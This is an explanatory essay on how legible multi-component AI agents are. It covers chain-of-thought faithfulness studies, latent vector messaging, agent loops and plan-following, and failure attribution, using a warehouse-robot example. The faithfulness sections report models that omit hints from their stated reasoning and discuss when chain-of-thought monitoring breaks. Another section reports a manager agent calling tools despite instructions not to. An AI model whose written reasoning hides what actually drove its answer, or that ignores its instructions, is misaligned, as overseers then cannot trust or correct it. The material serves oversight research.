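The best-known evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones comes from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They arranged worked examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

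In 2025 Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 70 percent of the time, with a range from 40 to 90 percent across models. The models were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had given the hinted answer before (36 percent) and most likely to acknowledge an answer key obtained without permission (79 percent).

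DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference came from more explicit hints, broader judging, and possible changes to the model. These percentages therefore reflect the particular test more than a fixed property of the model.

For pipelines, the more important comparison is between a reasoning model's "thinking" text and the separate answer that follows it. By a rough keyword count, the thinking text mentioned the hint about 88 percent of the time, but the answer mentioned it only 29 percent of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. If a harness passes on only the answer, the message can omit an influence that the thinking text states, so engineers should save both.

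Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated method with its computation. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found patterns inside the model that worked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60", along with others that did ordinary addition. When they asked the model for its method, its answer described adding the digits and carrying the one but left out the lookup.

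A message can also contain a good rule and the right facts but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this in simulated poker, where a program could work out the correct action. One model, Haiku, made this kind of mistake in about a third of its interpretable errors, and nearly all its misapplications of the rule were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. A reader can catch such errors from the text alone by applying the stated rule, but not when the text omits what really influenced the decision.

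### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A model's computation is spread over billions of weights, so any short account of it has to leave things out. If a model omits the hint only because it can't include everything, the hint should appear when the model writes several explanations. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90 percent of the time, but two other models did so less than 50 percent of the time. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts barely increased how often the models mentioned it.

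They also found that hints the text didn't mention could still affect the answer partly through the text. For example, a hint might lead the model to list only the arguments for one option. The text would then be part of the cause of the answer, so reading it would be useful.

This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as deception. But even an omission that isn't deceptive matters to someone who wants to predict what a component will do with another input. If the night shift's note changed the critic's verdict and the explanation didn't mention it, the engineer would wrongly expect the same verdict without the note.

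### Reasoning that has to be written down

Most of these hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. In one clue, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the maths problem is the brainteaser's solution plus 4.

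The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing the main steps nor mentioning the clue. Another model, which saw only the problem and the solver's text, detected 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of those that didn't.

METR's standard is lower than the one in Anthropic's study. A model that wrote out the calculation from the clue but claimed to have seen it in a dream would pass. The models did not reliably meet the stricter test of admitting that they used a clue, even when the clue was complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

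*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested 11 models from six families, including more recent ones. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answers without a hint. When the hint required a calculation, no model's rate of silently following it exceeded the no-hint baseline by more than about 5 points. Models that followed such a hint wrote out the calculation. The low rate may be partly because models couldn't work out the hint silently or weren't inclined to follow it.

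Models differ in what they have to write down. Most of the 11 models needed written steps for clues based on multiplying long numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. Models often wrote out steps they didn't need, though further training could change this.

For the warehouse, this suggests that a planner's text is more informative than a critic's. The planner probably has to write out steps to find an order for moving nine pallets, but the critic can produce a score of 0.91 without writing any. This also suggests that dividing a task among small components has a drawback. Dividing it this way puts more of the intermediate results into messages that people can read, but it also makes each component's job easier, so more of them may be able to do their jobs without writing down any reasoning.

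### Messages without words

According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed systems with several agents still coordinate only in natural language. Writing a message one token at a time is slow, and the text leaves out most of what the sender computed, so researchers are testing latent communication, in which one model sends another its internal numbers instead of text.

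Many of these methods use the key-value cache. As a language model reads or writes, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every fragment of text. To process the next fragment, the model compares it with the keys of earlier fragments to determine how much each one matters, then combines their values in those proportions. The cache stores the keys and values so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

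*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a method in which the program joins the sender's cache to the receiver's at every layer and renumbers the positions. The receiver then continues as if it had processed everything itself. This works directly between copies of the same model, but *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that different models generally need a trained translator.

Some senders also reason without words. A system called LatentMAS feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input, instead of choosing a word as an ordinary model would. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) points out that these steps have no corresponding text.

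*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early experiments in which its method was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text, and more accurate. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent improvements over text on maths, common-sense and programming tests, without additional training.

The trace no longer contains readable messages. An engineer can save the vectors and see which component sent them and when, but the manager would see a long list of numbers instead of "Pallet 4 to aisle C: six minutes, aisle C then full". Anthropic's method for describing activations in sentences might give a rough idea of what the vectors contain.

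Engineers can still test what a latent message does by replacing it. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared the receiver's accuracy A with its proper message, with a message about a different problem, and with no message. The total effect splits into two parts:

A(proper) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(proper) − A(other)]

The first bracket is the gain from receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the gain from content about the right problem. On competition maths, the proper message raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from the relevant content. For a larger Qwen model, the proper message added 10 points and a message about a different problem added 8.1. These figures are imprecise because the tests used only 60 and 40 problems.

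If two components exchanged text, an engineer could read a message and see that it was about the wrong problem, but with vectors the engineer would have to run an experiment like this one. Suppose the warehouse critic sent its objections to the planner as vectors. Replacing today's message with yesterday's might change the plan, which would show that the message affects the plan, but not whether it contained anything about the fire exit.

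## Who decides which component runs next?

The warehouse robot's controller runs the other components in a fixed order. In many current agents, a language model decides what runs next.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a post from December 2024, gave the two designs their usual names. In a workflow, language models and tools follow paths that a programmer set in advance. In an agent, the model itself directs the process and chooses which tools to use. Under this narrower definition of "agent", the warehouse robot is a workflow.

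A workflow can still branch. For example, a model might sort customer messages into refund requests and technical questions, which then go to different prompts. The model's answer determines which branch runs, but the programmer wrote all the branches. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

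The post describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop fits in a few lines:

```
messages = [instructions, tool_descriptions, request]
for step in range(50):
    reply = model(messages)
    if reply.tool is None:
        break
    result = run(reply.tool, reply.arguments)
    messages = messages + [reply, result]
```

On each pass, the program sends the model everything that has happened so far, runs the tool the model selects, and adds the result to the messages. It stops when the model selects no tool, or after 50 steps.

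Zhu and Cai call this kind of loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". An engineer can understand every line of it and still have almost no idea what the agent will do. An agent running the same lines could clear a loading bay or book a flight. With six tools, the loop allows 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, different sequences of ten calls, not counting the different arguments each call could have. The sequence that occurs depends on the messages and on the model's weights.

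### How real harnesses divide control

Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold*, partly to find out what decides each agent's next step.

| What decides the next step | Agents | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Aider | The user picks the files and runs the searches, and the model has no tools |
| The harness | Agentless, AutoCodeRover | Code runs the stages in order, and the model makes decisions within a stage |
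| The model | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI and six others | The model picks a tool at every step |
| The harness and the model | Prometheus | The model picks tools within a stage, and code picks the next stage |

The table's categories overlap, since 11 of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop. Aider waits for the user between edits, but after each edit it runs tests and prompts the model to repair any failures without consulting the user. A configuration setting determines whether Moatless Tools runs its inner agent in a plain loop or a tree search, so a person would need the settings as well as the code to know which one ran.

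Someone who doesn't know the harness can also misread a trace. In the version of Agentless for Anthropic's models, the model calls an editing tool and always receives the reply "File is successfully edited", whatever it sends. The harness collects the edits and applies them later, so a reader of the trace would reasonably but wrongly conclude that each edit had already changed the file.

### One instruction, three runs

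Suppose the warehouse engineer replaces the controller with the loop above. The model can now call six tools: `look`, `parse_goal`, `plan`, `critique`, `move` and `ask_manager`. On three afternoons, with the same nine pallets in the bay, the manager gives the same instruction as before.

| Run | Calls, in order | Bay empty at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look, parse_goal, plan, critique, nine moves | 17:41 |
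| 2 | look, plan, four moves, look, plan, five moves | 17:36 |
| 3 | parse_goal, look, plan, critique, plan, critique, nine moves | 17:52 |

All three runs meet the deadline, and a test that checked only the result would rank the second highest. But that run used neither the goal parser nor the critic, so nothing checked the plan before the robot moved. The agent diagram is the same for all three runs, with a line joining the model to the critic. The manager could tell from the old diagram that the critic scores every plan, but the new one shows only that the critic is available, so the manager has to read the trace afterwards to find out whether it ran.

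Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, measured this kind of variation in a toy calculator made of three agents that share one language model. One agent breaks expressions into steps, one calculates with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegates the work. The manager's prompt included an instruction to leave the tools to the other agents. The researchers ran the calculator 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and used process mining to reconstruct a flowchart from the logs.

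In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools itself. The calculating agent sometimes called the tool for parentheses, although the sum has none, because the model had added some. The researchers then gave the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, which looked like a hard limit, but it still called some. The calculating agent made all the calls only after the researchers also made the wording of the task and the manager's prompt stricter. This fix relied on the model following its instructions, and the researchers tested it on one sum.

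Their paper also shows how many runs an engineer needs. If a path occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An engineer needs 299 runs, slightly more than the researchers had, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a path that occurs 1 percent of the time. Those runs cover only a single input, but the warehouse robot receives differently worded instructions every day.

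Other researchers have found similar differences in more realistic agents. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), a study of agents that handle café orders, reports that when dealing with similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example of two runs with identical prompts in which an agent gave the same correct answer about some code but looked things up in only one of them.

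Engineers can detect such differences by checking traces against rules about order. *AgentLTL* provides a framework for this, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds skipped handoffs by comparing every handoff between payment agents with the expected sequence. A rule that `critique` must come before the first `move` would flag the robot's second run, but only after the pallets had moved.

Evidence also suggests that agents behave more regularly than the loop requires. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that traces reduce to compact state machines, which are diagrams of steps and the transitions between them. These machines help predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail. The warehouse manager may therefore learn more from a diagram drawn from past runs than from the designer's diagram. But it only summarizes what the agent has done so far, so it gives little information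 about rare paths or unfamiliar instructions.

### Do agents follow written plans?

Developers often ask the model to write a plan before it acts, which gives people something to read in advance. This helps only if the agent then follows the plan.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on text-based household tasks, two sets of web tasks, and real bug reports. Each model chose a type of plan and wrote a plan of that type. An ordinary agent loop then carried out the task with the plan in its prompt. A program compared the plan with the actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check occurred in the planned order. It allowed extra actions between steps.

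| Tasks | Runs that followed the plan (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Bug reports (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |

The models followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. The drop is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If the models got each step right 85 percent of the time, the share would fall only from 44 percent for five steps to 32 percent for seven.

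The exact percentages are unreliable. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). This low agreement is also a legibility problem, because two people could read the same plan and trace and disagree about whether the agent had done what it planned.

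Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that carry out a plan in code, so the order of steps no longer depends on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household tasks rose from 48 percent with the plan in the prompt to 84 percent with a harness that works through a tree of subgoals. A harness that tries several plans and keeps the best result reached 92 percent, but it gets more attempts. On bug reports, the best harness raised success from 36 to 44 percent. But enforcing the order doesn't ensure the agent finishes. A harness that followed a fixed list of steps completed it all in only 54 to 73 percent of household tasks before its budget ran out.

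*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of plans that developers write. It examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. SWE-agent's standard prompt tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study compared this plan with seven alternatives, including no plan. These broad phases are much easier to recognise than the steps of a freely written plan. Two people and the researchers' program agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to (a score of 0.99).

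The standard plan helped all four models fix more bugs, but they often departed from it in ways that reflected their training:

- With no plan in the prompt, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through most of the standard phases. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it.
- When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway.
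- When the plan put the patch before the reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first.

Two plans guide the agent, one in the prompt and one that training has put into the weights, and people can read only the one in the prompt. Repeating this written plan every five steps improved success for all the models, which suggests that its influence fades as messages accumulate.

Small changes to the plan could also have effects that nobody would guess from reading it. After the researchers deleted the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, even though the shortened plan contained nothing about their format. Many of those runs ended early because of repeated errors.

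### Control in the code or in the weights

An agent needs rules for when to stop, what to remember, when to retry and which actions to allow. Developers can write these rules into the harness, or training can put them into the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between the two the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division between mind and body, and compares three places to put control:

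| Where control lies | Expected gains | Expected costs |
|---|---|---|
| With people, while the model only advises | The model can't act on its own | People may trust bad advice or stop checking it |
| Largely in the harness | Developers can log, restrict and replace parts | Small changes to prompts or formats can change behaviour, and errors add up over long tasks |
| Largely in the trained model | The agent copes better with disturbances and depends less on the harness | People have fewer places to inspect or stop it |

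The paper argues for a design but reports no experiments, so its claim that control inside the model would provide robustness is a hypothesis. Its point about inspection is easier to accept. A harness can pass the model only text or structured data, and developers use this narrow channel to log and restrict what happens. The paper also warns that the channel "can look more legible than it is", because the reasons a model writes there may not be the actual reasons for its choice.

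The paper predicts that control will gradually move from the harness to the model. Models trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from errors, so the harness no longer needs rules for these decisions. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes the same shift for planning, tool use and memory. It describes pipelines as having "a degree of interpretability" but being rigid and brittle.

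When a learned model decides which component runs next, an engineer can no longer read rules such as the line of code that sends a robot to its charger. The robot may learn to recharge just as reliably, or more sensibly, but the engineer would have to run experiments to estimate the battery level at which it does so.

The harness still contributes a good deal. Rodionov compared a general agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, with one whose harness was designed for the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one experiment, a short script took over the general agent's decision about when to reset a game. The model was told never to reset, and the script reset the game whenever it was over. This change alone closed roughly 34 to 60 percent of the gap between the two agents. The script applied the rule every time but added no new information about the games, since the agent already had a description of when to reset.

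In another comparison, Rodionov changed a single instruction in the prompt to encourage the model to stop and report difficulties. When it did, the program told it to continue. Average scores on the games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The agent also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain. The script and the new instruction are both easy to read, and a reader can tell from the script that it will reset the game when the game is over. But nobody could have predicted from the instruction how often the model would stop, or how much that would help.

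### Agents that draw their own diagram

In the agents described so far, the components stay the same from run to run and only their order varies. Some agents can also create components during a run. Five of the 13 coding agents Rombaut studied can start sub-agents, which are copies of a model with their own prompts and tasks. In OpenCode, the model picks from a list of specialist sub-agents whose tools the harness restricts. In Codex CLI, the model decides when to start a sub-agent, what to tell it and when to collect the result, while the code limits the number of layers of sub-agents.

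If the warehouse model had this ability, it might start one sub-agent for each of three aisles on Monday and none on Tuesday. An engineer could draw an accurate diagram of Monday's agent only after Monday's run.

A model can also write a program that calls several tools, instead of naming one tool at a time. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) points out that engineers then have to record the steps that this generated code triggers while it runs, as well as the model's own calls. But generated code has an advantage over the plain loop. Suppose the warehouse model writes:

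```
for pallet in bay:
    move(pallet, nearest_free_place(pallet))
```

An engineer who reads the generated program before it runs can tell that the critic will not check anything, and that a pallet may end up at the fire exit if the exit counts as a free place. There was no such program to read before the robot's second run, because the model chose each call only after receiving the result of the previous one. People can inspect a generated program, as they can a goal file, but it covers only one run, and the next instruction will produce a different program.

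Since 2024, researchers have also used programs to search over whole agent designs, much as Eureka searches over reward functions. The resulting harness is ordinary code with a fixed structure, so people can read it to see which component runs when. But the search may have selected that structure only because it scored well, and it may have kept a component that the model labelled "critic" for some reason other than its criticism.

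### Limits that hold in any order

Many engineers would reply that they don't need to know the order of steps, as long as the agent can't do anything unacceptable in any order. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues for this view in detail and defines reliability as "the boundedness of failure modes".

Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a generative model may propose any explanation and any remedy. Ordinary code then checks the proposal, accepting only commands in a fixed format with values inside set limits, and tests them in a simulation before carrying them out. If the simulation predicts too much risk, the agent may reduce the vehicle's power, which is reversible. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person. Budgets limit how long the agent can run. Anthropic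 similarly recommends stopping conditions and says that agents can pause at checkpoints for human feedback.

The warehouse engineer could add a checkpoint to the loop just before it runs a tool:

```
if reply.tool == "move" and score_of_current_plan <= 0.8:
    refuse()
```

If the score starts at zero and returns to zero whenever the plan changes, the robot cannot move without a plan the critic has approved, whatever the model writes, so the second run becomes impossible. Prometheus uses a stricter version of the same idea by giving the model different tools at different stages. For example, the model can only read files while it is writing a test to reproduce a bug.

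Such limits rule out some actions for every input, so they partly answer the question of what the agent would do with another input. They also fix some of the order in which components run, such as the critic running before the motors. But the manager can't tell from them which of the remaining paths the agent will take, or why it took one.

How much these limits rule out depends on how narrow the tools are. Zhu and Cai regard typed calls, which name an operation and its arguments, as the most legible way for an agent to act, because a program can check each call before carrying it out. The robot's `move` takes a pallet and a place, so it is easy to check. Mini-swe-agent has a single tool that runs any shell command, so checking a call's format would rule out very little. Codex CLI deals with broad tools partly by having a second language model rate the risk of each call from 0 to 100 and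 blocking calls that score above 80. The limit then depends on another learned component, whose ratings are as hard to predict as any other critic's.

The engineer's checkpoint has the same weakness. The plan that left pallet 7 in front of the fire exit scored 0.91, so it would have passed. A check that blocked every `move` to the exit would have stopped that plan, and it would work regardless of the order of steps, with or without a critic.

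## When a pipeline fails, can anyone tell which part was responsible?

An engineer can add a check like that only after finding out what went wrong. The blocked fire exit was an easy case, because the goal file was a few lines long and the controller was ordinary code. Many failed runs contain dozens of messages between language models, and a mistake in one message may not show until much later. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" to mean searching for the component and step that caused a failure.

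### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause.

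Suppose a language model does the warehouse robot's planning, and the manager asks for pallet 4 to go somewhere away from the heaters, which are in aisle C.

| Step | Component | What it does | Would correcting it have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception | Finds pallet 4 but records the wrong colour | No |
| 2 | Planner | Plans to put pallet 4 in aisle C | Yes |
| 3 | Critic | Approves the plan | Yes, if the planner then wrote a better one |
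| 4 | Controller | Picks up pallet 4 | It made no mistake |
| 5 | Controller | Sets pallet 4 down in aisle C | Yes |

The planner is responsible because it made the earliest decisive mistake, at step 2. Someone in the warehouse would notice only step 5, where the robot followed the plan.

The corrected run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ never took place, so in practice people read the record and judge what would have happened. The steps before *t* stay the same and the later ones change to fit the correction, but the definition isn't entirely clear about how much they may change. If unrelated later mistakes could also disappear, even correcting the colour at step 1 would count as decisive.

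### The Who&When dataset

The same researchers collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks were realistic questions that often required searching the web or reading files. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a new team of components for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of five components that people designed.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves and, for each run, named the responsible component, the decisive step and the reason. This took about 84 hours. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers and settled those by discussion. Because only one expert judged each run at first, the dataset doesn't show how often two people would have chosen the same step independently.

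GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the experts' answers. It named the right component most often when it read the whole record at once (53.5 percent correct), and the right step most often when it read the record one step at a time (14.2 percent). Random guessing would have been right about 21 percent of the time for components and 12 percent for steps. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

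Answers that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined across many runs. For Magentic-One, all three methods in the study attributed the most failures to the web-browsing component, as the experts did. A developer could use that to decide where to start, without trusting the answer for any particular run.

### Progress in 2026

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a method called CHIEF, which has a language model organise the record before looking for the mistake:

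1. It divides the run into subtasks and notes what each component observed, thought, did and got back.
2. It links the steps that passed data to each other.
3. It writes a description of what a correct result for each subtask would look like.
4. It works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks, then components, then steps that don't match the description.
5. It discards mistakes that a step inherited from an earlier one, and mistakes that a later step repaired.

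In the five-step run, CHIEF should find that the controller had received a bad plan and move back to the planner.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network, trained on thousands of artificial failures, to give every step an error score. Scoring a short run takes 0.6 seconds. The three highest-scoring steps include the faulty one in about 60 percent of short runs and 30 percent of long ones. The scoring favours early steps by design, which adds about three percentage points to its accuracy. The scores come without explanations, so an engineer who relies on them is using one opaque component to find the fault in another.

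*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), the most recent method, gives the language model less to read. A program starts from the final result and looks for earlier steps connected to it by a handoff or by a repeated number, name or phrase. It shows the model these steps in detail and the rest of the run only in outline. Two models found the right step in 37 to 39 percent of the Who&When runs when they read everything, and in 45 to 47 percent with CoLFA.

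In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with simple prompts. The table shows how often each method found the exact step responsible for the failure.

| Method | Short runs (assembled teams) | Long runs (Magentic-One) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20% | 8% |
| StepFinder | 30% | 23% |
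| CHIEF, original results | 52% | 29% |
| CHIEF, rerun for the CoLFA study | 37–41% | 10–14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 46% | 39% |
| CoLFA with three different models | 52–55% | 28–33% |

Conditions differ between studies, and the percentages for the simple prompts imply that Zheng and colleagues used only 28 long runs, so small differences in scores are weak evidence. But a strong model with a simple prompt now does about as well as the specialised methods, which suggests that much of the progress came from better models. CHIEF's scores fell sharply in the rerun, which used different language models. Identifying the component responsible is still easier than identifying the step, and Claude Opus 5 identified the correct component in 82 percent of the long runs.

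Small models may also contain more information about a failure than their answers show. A Qwen model with seven billion weights identified the right step in at most 14 percent of short runs, but a simple classifier that read its activations found it in 48 percent. The classifier had been trained on labelled runs to recognize what decisive mistakes tend to look like, so some of the difference comes from that training rather than from anything the model had computed.

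The responsible step is even harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In one of them, a component that searched for accommodation treated nightly prices as totals for two nights. Later components built a travel plan on these prices and checked it several times. They corrected a separate error in the budget for food and activities, but the hotel cost stayed wrong. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive mistake. The paper's own method found the exact step in 24 percent of runs, and CoLFA did about equally well.

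### What the record has to contain

The Who&When records contain what each component wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that these gaps prevent developers from reliably identifying the cause of failure in at least 21 percent of the runs. They built TraceElephant, a collection of complete records from 220 failed runs: 85 from automatically assembled teams, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from the coding agent SWE-agent.

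A small program between each system and its language model made the records by copying every request and reply. For each step, the record gives the component's name, full input, output and the results of any tools it used. A general description lists every component's prompt and tools and includes the system's code.

GPT-4o searched these records for the cause, opening individual steps as it needed them. The researchers then repeated the test with parts of the records hidden:

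| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No general description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that complete records improved the model's accuracy at identifying the responsible step by a relative 76.5 percent. The absolute gain was 13 percentage points, and the model still chose the wrong step in about 70 percent of runs.

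The hidden inputs included each component's prompt, the part of the history it had access to, and any text or tool results the harness had added. Without them, an engineer can't tell whether a component failed to use a fact or never received it. In the five-step run, the outputs alone would suggest that the planner had failed to account for the heaters. The saved input might show that the harness had shortened the instruction to "Store pallet 4", in which case the fault would be in the harness and replacing the planner wouldn't help.

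Developers of modular agents should therefore save each component's input as well as its output. The harness may shorten, reorder or add to an output before passing it to the next component, so the outputs alone may not show what each component received. Recording both is fairly easy in a modular design, because the code already defines where each component begins and ends.

Mistakes early in a run remain hard to find even with complete records. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found 8 percent of the decisive steps in the first third and 52 percent of those in the last third. Bad plans usually come early, and their effects may not appear until another component acts on them.

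TraceElephant also includes working copies of the systems, so a method can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. In one experiment, a program reran the system up to a suspected step, changed the input to prevent the mistake and observed the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30 to 33 percent. The researchers didn't run the task to the end, partly because random variation grows with every step and partly because they had found that correcting one step often isn't enough for the task to succeed.

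### One failure, several answers

That finding is a problem for the definition of a decisive error, which assumes that a single correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose the planner chooses the wrong aisle and the controller also picks up the wrong pallet. Correcting only one of these mistakes would not prevent the failure, so by that definition neither is decisive.

Definitions of responsibility can also give different answers for the same run. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component has the job of catching mistakes, the run can still recover until that component misses one. In the five-step run, this makes the critic responsible, whereas the Who&When definition makes the planner responsible. Both answers are useful, because one developer may want better plans while another expects some bad plans and relies on the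 critic to stop them.

People disagree even when they use the same definition. For LongRCA, 22 computer science students labelled the runs. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same component 66 percent of the time and the same step 40 percent of the time. In 38 percent of these pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts settled the disagreements afterwards, but the students' low agreement makes an automatic method that finds the official step in 24 percent of runs look less poor.

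TraceElephant's three annotators, experienced developers who had complete records, agreed fairly well before any discussion. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. The runs and the people were different, so this doesn't prove that complete records reduce disagreement, though it would make sense if they did.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Agreement was low. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16 percent were marked by all three experts and 56 percent by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. For example, one person may expect a component to search the web first, while another accepts it starting with code.

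In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that language models seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier tests accepted only one. They scored models on how well they ranked the steps by the number of experts who had marked each step, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On the Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. The model's ranking was much better than chance but far from the experts' ranking, so the strictness of earlier tests probably explains only part of the low scores.

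### Repairs that make the whole worse

Even when an engineer finds a faulty component, fixing it may not fix the agent. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested this on a system that captions photographs using three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the sentence that best fits the picture.

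Building better components would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers paid online workers to correct the existing components' outputs for 1,000 photographs. They ran the rest of the system on the corrected outputs, and workers rated the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
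| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a bear with glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent.

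Sometimes no single component was responsible. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector listed "blender" with a low score, the language model used it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker picked that sentence.

The method works only if people can read and correct what the components pass to each other. An engineer could use it on the warehouse robot's goal files, but not on vectors exchanged between components.

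D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the general problem in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". It can arise when one component learns to compensate for another's errors, as the robot's world model might if engineers trained it together with a faulty heuristic.

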